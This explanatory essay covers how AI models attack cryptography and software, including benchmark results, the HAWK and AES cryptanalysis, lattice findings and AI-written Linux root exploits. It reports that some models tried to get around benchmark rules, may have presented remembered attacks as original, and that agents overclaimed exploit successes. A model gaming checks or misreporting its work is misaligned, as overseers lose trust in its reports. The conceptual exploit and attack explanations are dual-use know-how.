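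Impagliazzo thought in 1995 that the real world looked most like Cryptomania, because as far as anyone knew, the public-key scheme RSA was secure. But he called the existence of public-key cryptography "fragile at best". There was no theoretical reason why factoring should be hard. People believed it was hard because more than twenty years of intense research had not produced a good method, yet the methods had improved enormously in that time.

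We don't know which world we live in. Quanta Magazine's *Which Computational Universe Do We Live In?* (2022) reports that Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass have found a single problem on which part of the answer depends. The problem is computing a string's time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, roughly the length of the shortest program that prints the string within a time limit. If this is hard on average, one-way functions exist and we are at least in Minicrypt. If it is easy on average, cryptography based on one-way functions is impossible. Nobody has yet proved which is true.

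A superintelligence couldn't change which of Impagliazzo's worlds we live in, because that is a mathematical fact, but it might find out which one it is. Impagliazzo assumes that if a fast algorithm exists, the inhabitants know it, and this needn't be true of us. We could be living in Algorithmica and using AES only because nobody has noticed. A superintelligence could narrow the gap between the best attack we know and the best attack there is. For AES the gap might be zero, in which case a superintelligence would have no advantage except speed. I don't think anyone can say how likely that is.

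These are also claims about how difficulty grows as problems get larger, while AES has three fixed key sizes. An algorithm whose running time grew as the hundredth power of the key length would be polynomial but too slow to be useful to an attacker. Conversely, even if we live in Cryptomania, the cipher we chose could still be weak.

### What quantum computers change

Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm is an example of a real shortcut. It factors large numbers and solves the discrete logarithm problem, on which elliptic-curve cryptography depends, in polynomial time. It needs a quantum computer, whose basic units (qubits) can be in a combination of 0 and 1. *Brace for impact* (2025) explains that the algorithm works by finding periods. For example, 15 can be factored using the powers of 7. Their remainders after division by 15 are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then the sequence repeats, so the period is four.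 Raising 7 to half the period gives 7² = 49. Of the numbers on either side, 48 shares the factor 3 with 15 and 50 shares the factor 5, so 15 = 3 × 5.

If a starting number doesn't work, one tries another. For the 617-digit numbers in common RSA keys, the period is far too long to find by listing the powers. A quantum computer can prepare a combination of all the powers at once and extract the period with an operation called the quantum Fourier transform. The method works because multiplication has a regular structure.

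Nobody has a quantum computer that can break 2048-bit RSA, but estimates of how large it would need to be keep falling. According to ScienceAlert's *Encryption That Protects Your Bank Account Could Fall to a Quantum Computer*, the estimate fell from 20 million qubits in 2019 to under a million in 2025. In late October 2026, the company Alice & Bob put it at 22,593 "cat qubits", a type that suppresses one kind of error, running for 3.14 days. That result had not been peer reviewed, and the estimates assume different hardware, so they aren't directly comparable.

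*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimated that fewer than half a million physical qubits could break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key in minutes. The team, most of whom work at Google, withheld the details of their circuits and published a cryptographic proof that they had the circuits. One of their designs needs 70 million of the most resource-intensive logical operations. By November, *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) was citing another group's designs, which need 25 to 28 million.

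Mitchell points out in *New quantum study raises concerns for online banking security* that these reductions come from algorithms, error correction and hardware designs on paper. A superintelligence might speed up this kind of work, but it would still need somebody to build the machine. Live Science's *Quantum computers need just 10,000 qubits* reported in 2026 that the best processors had only hundreds of qubits.

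Quantum computers weaken AES much less. Grover's algorithm can search N possibilities in about √N steps. In *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda explains that these steps have to happen one after another, so the common claim that the algorithm cuts a 128-bit key to 64 bits of security is misleading. At a microsecond each, 2^64 steps would take more than half a million years, and each step takes hundreds of operations.

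Dividing a search among many machines helps less with Grover's algorithm than with an ordinary search. If 2^16 machines share an ordinary search, each does 2^16 times less work. Grover's algorithm takes a number of steps proportional to the square root of the number of keys, so each machine does only 2^8 times less work, and the total rises by a factor of 2^8. Christof Zalka proved in 1997 that there is no better way to divide the quantum search. Valsorda calculates that breaking a 128-bit AES key within ten years would take about 140 trillion quantum circuits, each with 724 logical (error-corrected) qubits, all running for the whole decade. NIST also expects AES-128 to remain secure for decades, provided that nobody finds a new weakness in AES.

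### Why public-key schemes are more exposed

In July 2026, the day after Anthropic published two cryptanalysis results from one of its models, the cryptographer Matthew Green argued that intelligence is a greater threat to public-key schemes than to symmetric (secret-key) ciphers like AES. Designers can make symmetric ciphers as messy as they like. These ciphers mix up data in ways that are quick to carry out and hard to untangle, and Green doubts that more intelligence alone will untangle them.

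Public-key encryption can't be messy in this way, because it needs a mathematical operation that is easy to do but hard to reverse, with a trapdoor that lets the owner of the private key reverse it. People have found only a handful of these, based on factoring, discrete logarithms, lattices and error-correcting codes. Green says too few people have studied them for us to be sure that no good attacks remain, especially on the newer ones. An attacker may be able to use the same structure that makes such a scheme work, as Shor did.

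The recent history of lattices supports him. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and ML-KEM, the main new standard for key agreement meant to resist quantum computers, relies on the difficulty of certain lattice problems. *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), a post on the cr.yp.to blog, describes a 2010 paper that proposed lattices of dimension 256 and estimated that breaking them would take about 2^150 operations. Many later attacks each removed a few bits, and the true figure is now far lower. Breaking some lattice schemes has been proved as hard as solving the worst cases of a lattice problem, but the best complete proof needs dimensions above 10,000, while ML-KEM uses at most 1,024. The post is a polemic against using ML-KEM without an older scheme alongside it, and none of these attacks comes close to breaking ML-KEM. Still, more intelligence would probably speed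 up this kind of gradual erosion.

I find Green's argument convincing as a comparison, but it doesn't show that symmetric ciphers are safe. Messiness can hide a weakness from everyone, including the designers. MD5, a messy hash function, was widely used when researchers found a practical way in 2004 to make two inputs with the same hash. A superintelligence might see patterns in AES that look like noise to us. If public-key encryption failed and AES held, we would be in roughly the position of Minicrypt's inhabitants.

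### Sound ciphers, unsafe messages

Suppose Ana uses the same one-time pad for two messages. An eavesdropper who compares the two ciphertexts bit by bit cancels out the key and gets the difference between the messages. If the ciphertexts are 10 and 11, the messages differ only in their second bit, so they must be "pay" and "wait", or "cancel" and "call me", in either order. This narrows sixteen possible pairs to four. With long messages in English, usually only one pair makes sense. Intelligence helps here because the attacker has to guess plausible phrases and test whether they fit. American codebreakers read Soviet messages in the 1940s because the Soviets had reused pads. This is consistent with Shannon's theorem, which assumes a fresh key for each message.

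AES under a weak password fails for a different reason. The attacker can guess the key, although AES itself is as strong as ever. If Ana's software makes the key from one of the ten billion most likely passwords, the attacker has about 2^33 possibilities to try instead of 2^128. At five nanoseconds each, that takes less than a minute. Software can deliberately slow down each guess. At a tenth of a second per guess, the same search would take one processor about 32 years, though a thousand processors would finish in 12 days. An AI that had read Ana's messages might find the password much sooner by trying her dog's name first. Against a truly random key, it would have no reason to try any key before any other.

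The third case is more worrying because Ana does nothing wrong. When her phone connects to the bank, the two use public-key cryptography to agree on a fresh AES key, which then encrypts the conversation. Someone on the café's network records everything. He can't read it today, but he can keep it until a quantum computer or new mathematics breaks the key agreement. He then recovers the AES key and reads the conversation without attacking AES. Security engineers call this "harvest now, decrypt later". Every scheme that protects a message therefore has to stay unbroken for as long as the message is sensitive, which may be a few months for a rent payment and a lifetime for medical records or an informant's name.

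An attacker needs only storage, not intelligence, to record encrypted conversations today that a superintelligence might decrypt decades from now. Moving to a better scheme protects future conversations but not the ones already recorded. Signatures are mostly less exposed, since forging Ana's signature in 2045 won't redirect the rent she paid in 2026. An exception is property that a signature still controls, such as bitcoin. Babbush and colleagues count over 1.7 million bitcoins in an old format that exposes the public key. Many of the owners have lost their private keys or abandoned the coins, so nobody can move those coins to a safer scheme before someone can forge the signatures.

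## How well AI systems break codes today

In 2019, Aron Gohr trained a neural network to attack Speck-32/64, a small cipher for devices with little computing power. He built on differential cryptanalysis, a standard technique in which the attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a fixed way and looks for traces of that difference in the ciphertexts. Gohr's network learned to distinguish these ciphertext pairs from random data, on versions of Speck with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real cipher. The network could do only that, and Gohr had chosen both the cipher and the technique. Today's general-purpose language models can read a cipher's source code, devise an attack and write the program to carry it out.

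### A test on real ciphers

*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) collects 191 codebreaking tasks, most of them from four competitions that NIST held to choose its standards. Cryptographers proposed these schemes in earnest, without planting weaknesses, and some of the flaws went unnoticed for years. Three members of the research team work for the AI company Anthropic, whose model did best, but the team has published the benchmark for others to use.

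Tier 1 contains 49 schemes with known practical attacks. Tier 2 contains 142 schemes with almost no published attacks that can be run in a reasonable time. The models attack these schemes at full strength and in weakened versions with, for example, shorter keys or fewer rounds. A separate challenge set has seven well-studied ciphers, including AES, with just enough rounds removed that a theoretical attack exists but would take far too long to run.

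The grading is automatic because each task is a game with a clear winner. The model works in a sealed container where it can read the scheme's source code. Another container holds a secret key and answers only the requests that the rules allow, such as encrypting a message of the model's choice. The model has two hours to write an attack program, which the benchmark then runs against fresh keys. In a key-recovery game, the program wins by outputting the key. In some other games, it sees the encryption of one of two messages and must identify which message was encrypted. Random guessing would be right half the time, so the program must win at least 17 games out of 20, which guessing would achieve about once in 800 attempts.

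The five models the team tested broke between 65% and 86% of the 49 schemes in Tier 1. GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, broke 32, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 broke 42. Nearly four fifths of each model's breaks exploited the scheme's design, and the rest exploited bugs in the designers' sample code. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, broke only nine of the 49 schemes.

When the models failed, they had usually found the right weakness but run out of time to turn it into a working program. With 16 hours instead of two, Mythos 5 broke 47 of the 49 schemes. Those it broke only with the extra time included SIKE, which had reached the fourth round of NIST's post-quantum competition before human mathematicians broke it. The model's version of their attack took almost nine hours.

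At full strength, the five models together broke 14 Tier 2 schemes, but only two of these breaks, those of SpoC and KINDI, exposed a flaw in the design itself. Ten others relied on bugs in the sample code, and two on gaps in the written specification.

SpoC encrypts and authenticates messages at the same time. It loads the key into an internal state and scrambles that state with a permutation, which anyone who knows the whole state can reverse. The 128-bit version skips the first scrambling if there is nothing to encrypt or authenticate. An attacker can request the encryption of an empty message and then of a single block, combine the answers to work out the full state one permutation after the start, and reverse the permutation to read off the key. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 found this attack independently, with the same two requests. Fluri and colleagues know of no earlier description of it.

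KINDI is a public-key scheme for agreeing on a shared secret key. Such schemes usually guard against tampering by re-encrypting the decrypted result and comparing it with the ciphertext received. KINDI's designers left out this step to save time, relying on an incorrect proof that only one ciphertext could lead to any given shared key. Mythos 5 recovered the private key by making small changes to ciphertexts and observing which ones still decrypted to the same shared key.

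Neither scheme won its competition, so experts probably had little reason to keep studying them. None of the models broke full-strength AES. When a model judged a scheme to be secure, it often spent its remaining time trying unsuccessfully to get around the game's rules, for example by resubmitting a forbidden ciphertext with different spacing.

### Recall or rediscovery

Every attack in Tier 1 is public, so a model might have read about it in training. Fluri and colleagues read the models' working notes to try to tell whether they had remembered the attacks or worked them out. In many cases, a model had reached a known break by a different route or found a variant of it, which suggests real analysis. But the notes are not fully reliable. While attacking a scheme called TRIAD, Mythos 5 wrote that "known attacks exist. But I must work from first principles". The rules forbade the models to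 look up attacks, which may have led them to present remembered attacks as their own derivations.

The team also gave a model the published attack on each scheme and let it try again. This helped less than one might expect. On one scheme, the paper led the model towards a key recovery that needed a lot of computation, and the model missed a forgery that needed much less, which it had found without the paper.

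The best control in this test was AIMer, a signature scheme that won a South Korean competition. Researchers published an efficient attack on it in May 2026, after the training data of all six models ended. The attack applies when someone uses the same secret with many different public values, and it gets harder with fewer values. The researchers' simple method needs about 109 values, and their more sophisticated one works with as few as 11. Two models recovered the secret with unlimited values, and two others both recovered it with 150 and with 25. All four used simple methods, and the two that succeeded with 25 used a trick for cancelling out the secret that is not in the published paper. No model succeeded with 15 or 11, and none rediscovered the sophisticated method.

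This suggests that in mid-2026 the models were good at combining and adapting elementary techniques but had trouble inventing new ones. However, the evidence comes from only one scheme, and luck played some part, since Mythos 5 failed with unlimited values and then succeeded with 25, although it could have ignored the extra values the first time.

### How an AI weakened HAWK

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks found by Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model. One was on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a NIST standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

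HAWK's public key describes a lattice in disguise, and the private key shows how to remove the disguise. The attack uses a symmetry of the lattice. A square grid, for example, looks the same after you turn it 90 degrees around one of its points. Lattices in many dimensions can have similar symmetries that are very hard to find. Earlier researchers had proved that efficiently finding a suitable symmetry would make an attack on HAWK possible, but nobody knew whether HAWK's lattice had one that could be found efficiently. The model found one and used it to shorten the search for the private key.

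For HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had published as a challenge, the expected work fell from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. At a billion operations a second, which is faster than the actual operations run, 2^64 would take almost 600 years and 2^38 less than five minutes. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that the attack took a few hours on one server to recover keys that could forge signatures for two of the challenges. It also reports that another team used OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK by a different mathematical method.

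The attack still cannot feasibly break the full-size versions of HAWK, because the work required grows exponentially with the size of the key. It roughly halves the security level, so the designers could have restored that level by doubling the key size. But HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, and they withdrew it instead. Qtonic Quantum, a company that sells security services, says the withdrawal came 17 hours after the public announcement. But Anthropic had told the designers about the attack in June, so they had weeks to check it.

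The project took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in computing. One Anthropic researcher supervised it, mostly giving advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. Several copies of the model worked in parallel and exchanged messages. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible, and another then found a way to make it work.

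### Seven rounds of AES

The other attack was on a weakened version of AES. AES-128 scrambles its input in ten rounds, and cryptanalysts study versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin the full cipher has. The difficulty rises very quickly with each added round. Fluri and colleagues put the best earlier attacks at about 2^16 operations for five rounds, 2^40 for six and 2^100 for seven, so an attack on seven rounds is much less than seven tenths of the way to breaking AES.

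The new attack improves on the meet-in-the-middle method, in which the attacker computes an enormous table in advance, then works backwards from the ciphertexts and looks for matches. In the earlier version, the attacker had to try all 256 possible values of an unknown quantity at one stage and look up each result. The model found a way to compute a fingerprint that is the same for every value, so one lookup replaces 256. It named this the Möbius Bridge. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but the model found other savings. Overall, the attack is 200 to 800 times faster than its predecessor, depending on how speed is measured.

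The attack is still impractical because the victim would have to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choice with the same key. At a billion messages a second, this would take more than a quadrillion years. The attacker's own work is about 2^89 operations, or one for about every 65,000 encryptions by the victim.

People contributed very little to the discovery other than persistence, but without that the model would have stopped on the first day. At first it made no serious attempt, and its early runs ended with the conclusion that AES was too well studied for there to be anything easy to find. A researcher told it that models tend to give up on such problems because they think they are impossible, and the model then rewrote its own set-up to search for new ideas. Over the next three days, the researcher sent only three more substantive messages, telling the model to look for new attacks,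 not to switch to another cipher, and not to settle for easy findings. None of the messages contained any cryptography. The model needed about a week and a billion tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes) to reach the final attack.

On his blog, Cryptography Engineering, Green calls the HAWK attack very meaningful, because HAWK had a real chance of becoming a standard and anyone can run the attack on the challenge version, but he describes the AES result as a modest improvement on work from 2013. Since nobody can run the AES attack, he isn't sure how much of the improvement is real. He points out that even the HAWK attack required no fundamentally new mathematics. The model applied well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before, which Green thinks AI is especially good at. He concluded in July that this was impressive but not yet superintelligent cryptanalysis.

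Anthropic also reported a third result, on LEA, a 24-round cipher for low-power devices. The best earlier attack on 13 of those rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages, which made it as impractical as the AES attack. Mythos Preview found one that needs fewer than 2^30 messages and runs on a desktop computer in under an hour. Unlike the AES attack, this one is practical, though it doesn't threaten the full cipher, and Anthropic had not finished studying the result in July. LEA has had far less scrutiny than AES. Anthropic expects that many other ciphers in use have also had too little scrutiny and may have weaknesses that models will soon be able to find.

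### The lattice papers of November 2026

HAWK was only a candidate standard, but on 30 November Anthropic published results about the mathematics behind two existing standards, ML-KEM and its counterpart for signatures, ML-DSA. ML-KEM already protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches the internet company Cloudflare, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026).

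Rumours had been spreading for two weeks, including false claims on social media that an AI had broken RSA. The papers don't concern RSA. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson on how, during that time, a cryptocurrency executive posted a hash of the main paper's title so that he could later prove he had known it. Someone else then used two AI models to guess plausible titles until one produced the same hash. This worked because the title was easy to guess, like a weak password, and it didn't break the hash function.

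Anthropic released four papers, all based on work by an unreleased version of Claude. The most important one gives a quantum algorithm for some of the lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. These standards keep their keys small by using structured lattices, in which an algebraic rule determines a large block of the lattice from a short list of numbers. The new algorithm uses this structure. As the cr.yp.to blog notes, the earlier official security analysis of Kyber, the scheme that became ML-KEM, stated that the best known attacks did not. Cryptographers therefore estimated the security of these lattices as if the structure weren't there.

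The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new and independent panel of 21 cryptographers, published an assessment on the same day. Anthropic had shared its results with several members two weeks earlier. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time as roughly

n^(poly(k) · log n)

where n is the size of each structured block, k is the number of blocks, and poly(k) is some polynomial in k. If k stays the same, this is called quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

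A made-up example shows why such an algorithm can be important in theory and useless in practice. Suppose the old attack takes 2^n operations and the new one takes n^(16 log n), with logarithms to base 2. For n = 256, the old attack takes 2^256 operations and the new one takes 2^1024, so the new one is far worse. For n = 4,096, the old attack takes 2^4096 and the new one takes 2^2304. Cryptographers call this an asymptotic improvement, because the new attack needs fewer operations once the blocks are large enough, and its advantage keeps growing with block size.

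ML-KEM and ML-DSA have small blocks, with n fixed at 256. Their stronger versions add blocks of the same size. ML-KEM uses two, three or four blocks, for up to 1,024 dimensions. The new algorithm's advantage therefore never applies, while the computation it needs rises steeply with each added block. Aaronson thinks the effect on real encryption may depend strongly on whether someone can make that computation grow more slowly with the number of blocks.

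CIRG calls the scale of the attack "galactic", a term computer scientists use for algorithms that are better in theory but need too much computation ever to be used. It says the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations even against the weakest versions of the two standards. Press reports differed on whether this figure counted operations or qubits, but CIRG's own statement gives it in operations. A quantum computer can reuse its qubits, so it needs far fewer qubits than operations. Thoughtworks' *Anthropic's cryptography papers* puts the requirement at billions of reliable qubits. No such machine exists, and one that large could easily break RSA with Shor's algorithm.

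The new attack is much slower than the best earlier attacks on these standards, which are themselves impractical. Keegan Ryan, an engineer at the security company Trail of Bits, says that it does "not yet" break them. Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) recommends that cryptographers reassess the strength of the keys and that everyone else do nothing for now. CIRG thinks it is reasonable to expect improvements to the attack soon, but doesn't know whether they would reduce the computation needed to break the actual standards. Anthropic says it tried and failed to make the attack practical. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), Anthropic still ranks ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest public-key schemes available, but has less long-term confidence in structured lattices than before.

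This fits Green's argument that public-key schemes are more vulnerable than ciphers like AES. An AI has found a way to exploit the structure that keeps ML-KEM's keys small, but only for lattices much larger than ML-KEM's.

The other three papers study how solving one lattice problem would help to solve another, and they refine estimates of how well existing attacks work, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. CIRG says that they strengthen the theoretical case for cryptography based on *unstructured* lattices, which is less efficient and isn't used in ML-KEM or ML-DSA. Anthropic also reported finding no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack with ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme. CIRG treats this as meaningful evidence that the unstructured schemes are secure. The strength of that evidence depends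 on how much effort went into the search, since Mythos Preview nearly stopped working on AES before it had properly started. CIRG has asked AI companies to publish what they attacked without success and how much effort they spent.

### Who checks the results

An attack that can be run is easy to check. Anyone can generate a HAWK-256 key, give the public half to Anthropic's program and see whether it recovers the private half. The AES attack can't be run, so people had to check the reasoning. The model found the attack in a week, but two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to be confident it was correct. They weren't cryptographers, so they had to spend several hundred hours learning enough to judge the claim and write the paper. Anthropic says its cryptography team now spends most of its time checking the model's results, and it expects human reviewers to become the bottleneck in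 the field.

Green agrees that this is the main problem. He uses such models in his own research, and writes that they're much better at producing results that look real than results that are real. Even without AI, finding a mistake can take some time. In April 2024, a paper claimed an efficient quantum attack on a lattice problem closely related to the new standards. According to AQtive Guard's *a close call lattice cryptography safe for now*, leading experts studied the paper for more than a week before finding the error. If models produced a plausible paper like that every few days, the same experts couldn't keep up.

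One remedy is to have computers check the proofs. Anthropic published its lattice results with proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A human or an AI writes a theorem and its proof in Lean, and Lean checks every step. It is very unlikely to accept an invalid proof, however long or convoluted.

But Lean only checks that the proof establishes the theorem *as written in Lean*. Someone still has to check that this theorem matches the one in the paper. If a definition is slightly off, a valid proof can establish a different theorem. Martin reported on 1 December that only AI models had compared the two versions for the lattice papers, and that no independent mathematicians had checked the proofs. A Lean proof about how an algorithm's running time grows also doesn't show how much computation the algorithm would need to break a real key. CIRG had to estimate that separately, with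 help from AI models.

A result from October shows that such gaps are real. OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard problem about satisfying many logical conditions at once, takes exponential time in the worst case. Computer scientists had relied on it for more than two decades. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the proof in Lean establishes a slightly weaker time bound than the paper claims, but it still refutes the conjecture. Russell Impagliazzo, who described the five worlds and helped propose the conjecture, agreed to help lead an independent review. He and the other two leaders asked people not to treat their involvement as certification, Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports.

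The new algorithm is still slower than polynomial, so the result wouldn't show that P equals NP. It matters here because confidence in the conjecture, like confidence in AES, rested on people's failure to find a shortcut. Researchers have already used the result to design algorithms for ordinary computers that attack structured lattices. CIRG describes these attacks as only slightly faster than exponential.

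Companies and governments are acting before the new papers have been fully checked. *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026) reported on 3 December that Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and others had joined the US National Security Agency in urging a fast move to post-quantum cryptography. Cloudflare brought forward its switch to quantum-resistant certificates, which prove a website's identity, from 2029 to 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears*. Moving early makes sense even if the new papers contain an error, because a much smaller quantum computer would break the older schemes.

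The shortage of reviewers does little to hold back attackers, because a thief whose program recovers real keys can see that it works. But the people who maintain the standards have to decide what to do about attacks that nobody can run, so they need experts to check the mathematics.

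## Finding and exploiting flaws in software

The cipher that Ana's bank uses is part of a program that runs on a phone or a server, and the key is stored somewhere on that machine. The program, the machine and the stored key are usually easier to attack than the cipher, so an attacker who wants to read Ana's messages rarely needs the kind of mathematics that weakened HAWK.

A flaw in encryption software can let attackers steal secrets without breaking the cipher, however strong it is. Heartbleed, which became public in 2014, was a flaw in OpenSSL, a shared library of encryption code that much of the web relied on. To check that a connection was still alive, a computer could send the server a short message to repeat, along with the message's length. OpenSSL didn't check that the stated length was correct. Someone could send one letter, claim that it was thousands of letters long, and get back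 that letter followed by whatever came next in the server's memory, which sometimes included passwords or the server's private key.

Claude Mythos Preview found vulnerabilities in several major cryptographic libraries before Anthropic had it work on HAWK and AES. Anthropic attributes all of them to mistakes in how programmers implemented the algorithms. Programmers can patch such a mistake without replacing the cipher, but if the cipher itself fails, everyone who uses it has to switch to another one.

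### From a bug to an exploit

A bug is any error in a program. Suppose the bank's server sets aside memory for a payment reference of 20 letters, and the next place in memory records whether the customer is a member of staff. The programmer forgot to limit the length of the reference. If Ana types 25 letters, the last five overwrite the staff record with nonsense, and the program crashes.

This bug is also a vulnerability, because an attacker can control what the staff record says by choosing the extra letters. An exploit would be a reference that reliably marks its sender as a member of staff. To write one, the attacker must know what comes after the reference in memory. Modern systems make this hard by rearranging the memory each time a program starts, so attackers often need a second flaw that reveals the arrangement. Many bugs of this kind never lead to an exploit because the extra letters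 overwrite something unimportant.

A count of flaws therefore says little about how many of them an attacker could exploit.

### How a model searches for flaws

Programmers have long looked for memory errors by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs and recording which ones crash it. A fuzzer doesn't need to understand the program, whereas a language model starts by reading the code. It might see that one function copies a payment reference without checking its length, and hypothesize that a long reference will overwrite other data in memory. It then writes a test and runs it on an isolated copy of the program. If the program crashes as predicted, the model tries to find out how much an attacker could control. If nothing happens, it revises the hypothesis or looks elsewhere.

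A model's attempts to find and exploit flaws can be scored without human judgment. Standard tools detect when a program writes outside its own memory. Checking an exploit can be even simpler. The tester puts a secret in a file that ordinary users can't open and sees whether the model's program can read it. Anthropic regularly runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst crash they cause on a five-step scale, from a simple crash to complete control of what the program does next.

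Finding and exploiting software flaws is unusually suitable work for AI because a computer can check the results. A model can be useful even if nine out of ten of its ideas are wrong, since testing them takes only computing time. Many copies of a model can search different parts of a program at once. Developers can also train a model on such tasks by rewarding it whenever the check succeeds, without paying experts to grade its answers. By contrast, people had to check the reasoning behind the AES attack by hand.

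Automatic checking works less well for some flaws. If a website lets one customer open another customer's statements, nothing crashes, and a test will catch the problem only if somebody has specified which customers may see which statements. Websites have many such flaws, which may be one reason why GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's specialized security model, found only 40.3% of the flaws in a benchmark for testing websites (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws*, 2026).

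### From planted flaws to real ones

In 2024, Google's Big Sleep, an AI system that looks for vulnerabilities, found a previously unknown memory error in the widely used database program SQLite. DARPA, which ran the contest that Mayhem won in 2016, held another, the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. The competing systems had to find and repair flaws that the organizers had planted in open-source software, and they also found some that were already there.

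General-purpose models have shown a limited ability to find software flaws. The security researcher Sean Heelan tested three of them on a flaw he already knew about in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. OpenAI's o3 found it in 8 of 100 runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in none, according to Beebom's *OpenAI’s o3 AI Found a Zero-Day Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel*. While auditing more of the code, o3 also found a flaw that was new to Heelan, and the Linux developers patched it.

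A success rate of 8% is still useful, because 30 independent runs would have about a 92% chance of producing at least one success. Somebody still has to pick out the right answer, which is easy if a computer can check the answers.

Progress after that was very fast. By OpenAI's own count, its models solved 27% of the company's hacking puzzles in August 2025 and 76% in November (Infosecurity Magazine, *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*). In February 2026, Fortune reported Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 had found over 500 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source libraries.

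Opus 4.6 was much worse at exploiting flaws than at finding them. It had found vulnerabilities in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript code on web pages, and Mozilla, the browser's developer, had patched them in the next version. Anthropic asked it to write exploits for these flaws in the old version, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic repeated the experiment with a newer model, Mythos Preview, which produced 181 working exploits and got partial control another 29 times.

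Mozilla's patches confirm that the flaws were real, but the count of 181 exploits comes from Anthropic, and it refers to successful attempts, not different vulnerabilities. The exploits worked in a JavaScript shell, which runs the JavaScript engine without the rest of the browser, so an attacker would still have needed a way past Firefox's other protections to take over Ana's computer. Even so, going from two successes to 181 is a very large improvement at exploiting flaws.

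By May, the UK government's AI Security Institute had found that OpenAI's generally available GPT-5.5 was comparable to Anthropic's Mythos at finding vulnerabilities. Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) also links to an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well with more scaffolding (the instructions and software that organize a model's work). Results like these therefore depend partly on the people who build the scaffolding.

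### Firefox again

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected security teams on 5 November 2026. OpenAI researchers had already used the model to find 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox that Mozilla rated as high severity. This is probably the best-confirmed of the large counts of vulnerabilities found by AI, because Firefox's own maintainers rated the flaws. Mozilla has released fixes for many of them.

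Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Firefox, said that GPT-6 Cyber found flaws in the browser even after several generations of frontier models had helped to harden its code (quoted in Help Net Security, *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed*, 2026). This suggests that a search by one model can leave many flaws for a better model to find. Mozilla's security team uses GPT-6 Cyber, so it isn't completely disinterested, but it has little to gain from exaggerating the flaws in its own browser.

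A severity rating is a judgement about what a flaw could allow an attacker to do. Mozilla can rate a flaw as high severity even if no one has written an exploit for it, so the 81 flaws are mainly evidence about finding flaws rather than exploiting them.

### 948 ways to take over a Linux machine

The Linux kernel has over 40 million lines of code and runs Android phones, supercomputers and much of the cloud. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a run in which the company's model wrote working exploits for 948 separate kernel vulnerabilities, along with proposed patches. Each exploit gives an ordinary user root access, which means complete control of the machine.

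Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes how AI agents found and exploited flaws in Linux. One group of agents picked out the security-relevant code that ordinary users can reach, about 7% of the total. Another group read this code and reported 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours. Other agents tried to trigger each flaw on an isolated virtual machine, and in 30 hours they reproduced 1,724, or about three quarters. Agents then wrote 1,169 working root exploits for the most promising flaws, on machines running a common desktop version of Linux with its standard protections switched on. Many of these used the same flaw as another exploit, so the final count is 948.

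The run cost about $1.2 million, or roughly $1,280 for each of the 948. OpenAI's researchers looked closely at a sample of 166 exploits and found ten techniques that neither they nor outside specialists in kernel exploitation had seen before. ETV Bharat reports that the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had exploited 166 vulnerabilities on the same system, so most of the increase seems to come from the better model and not from the scaffolding.

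OpenAI made these measurements itself, and its first results were partly wrong. In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successes, but human reviewers found that 20 of those exploits had gained root access through an unknown flaw instead of the one they were supposed to use. Counting them would have overstated the number of exploitable flaws. OpenAI then tightened the rules and added an independent check that each exploit uses the right flaw.

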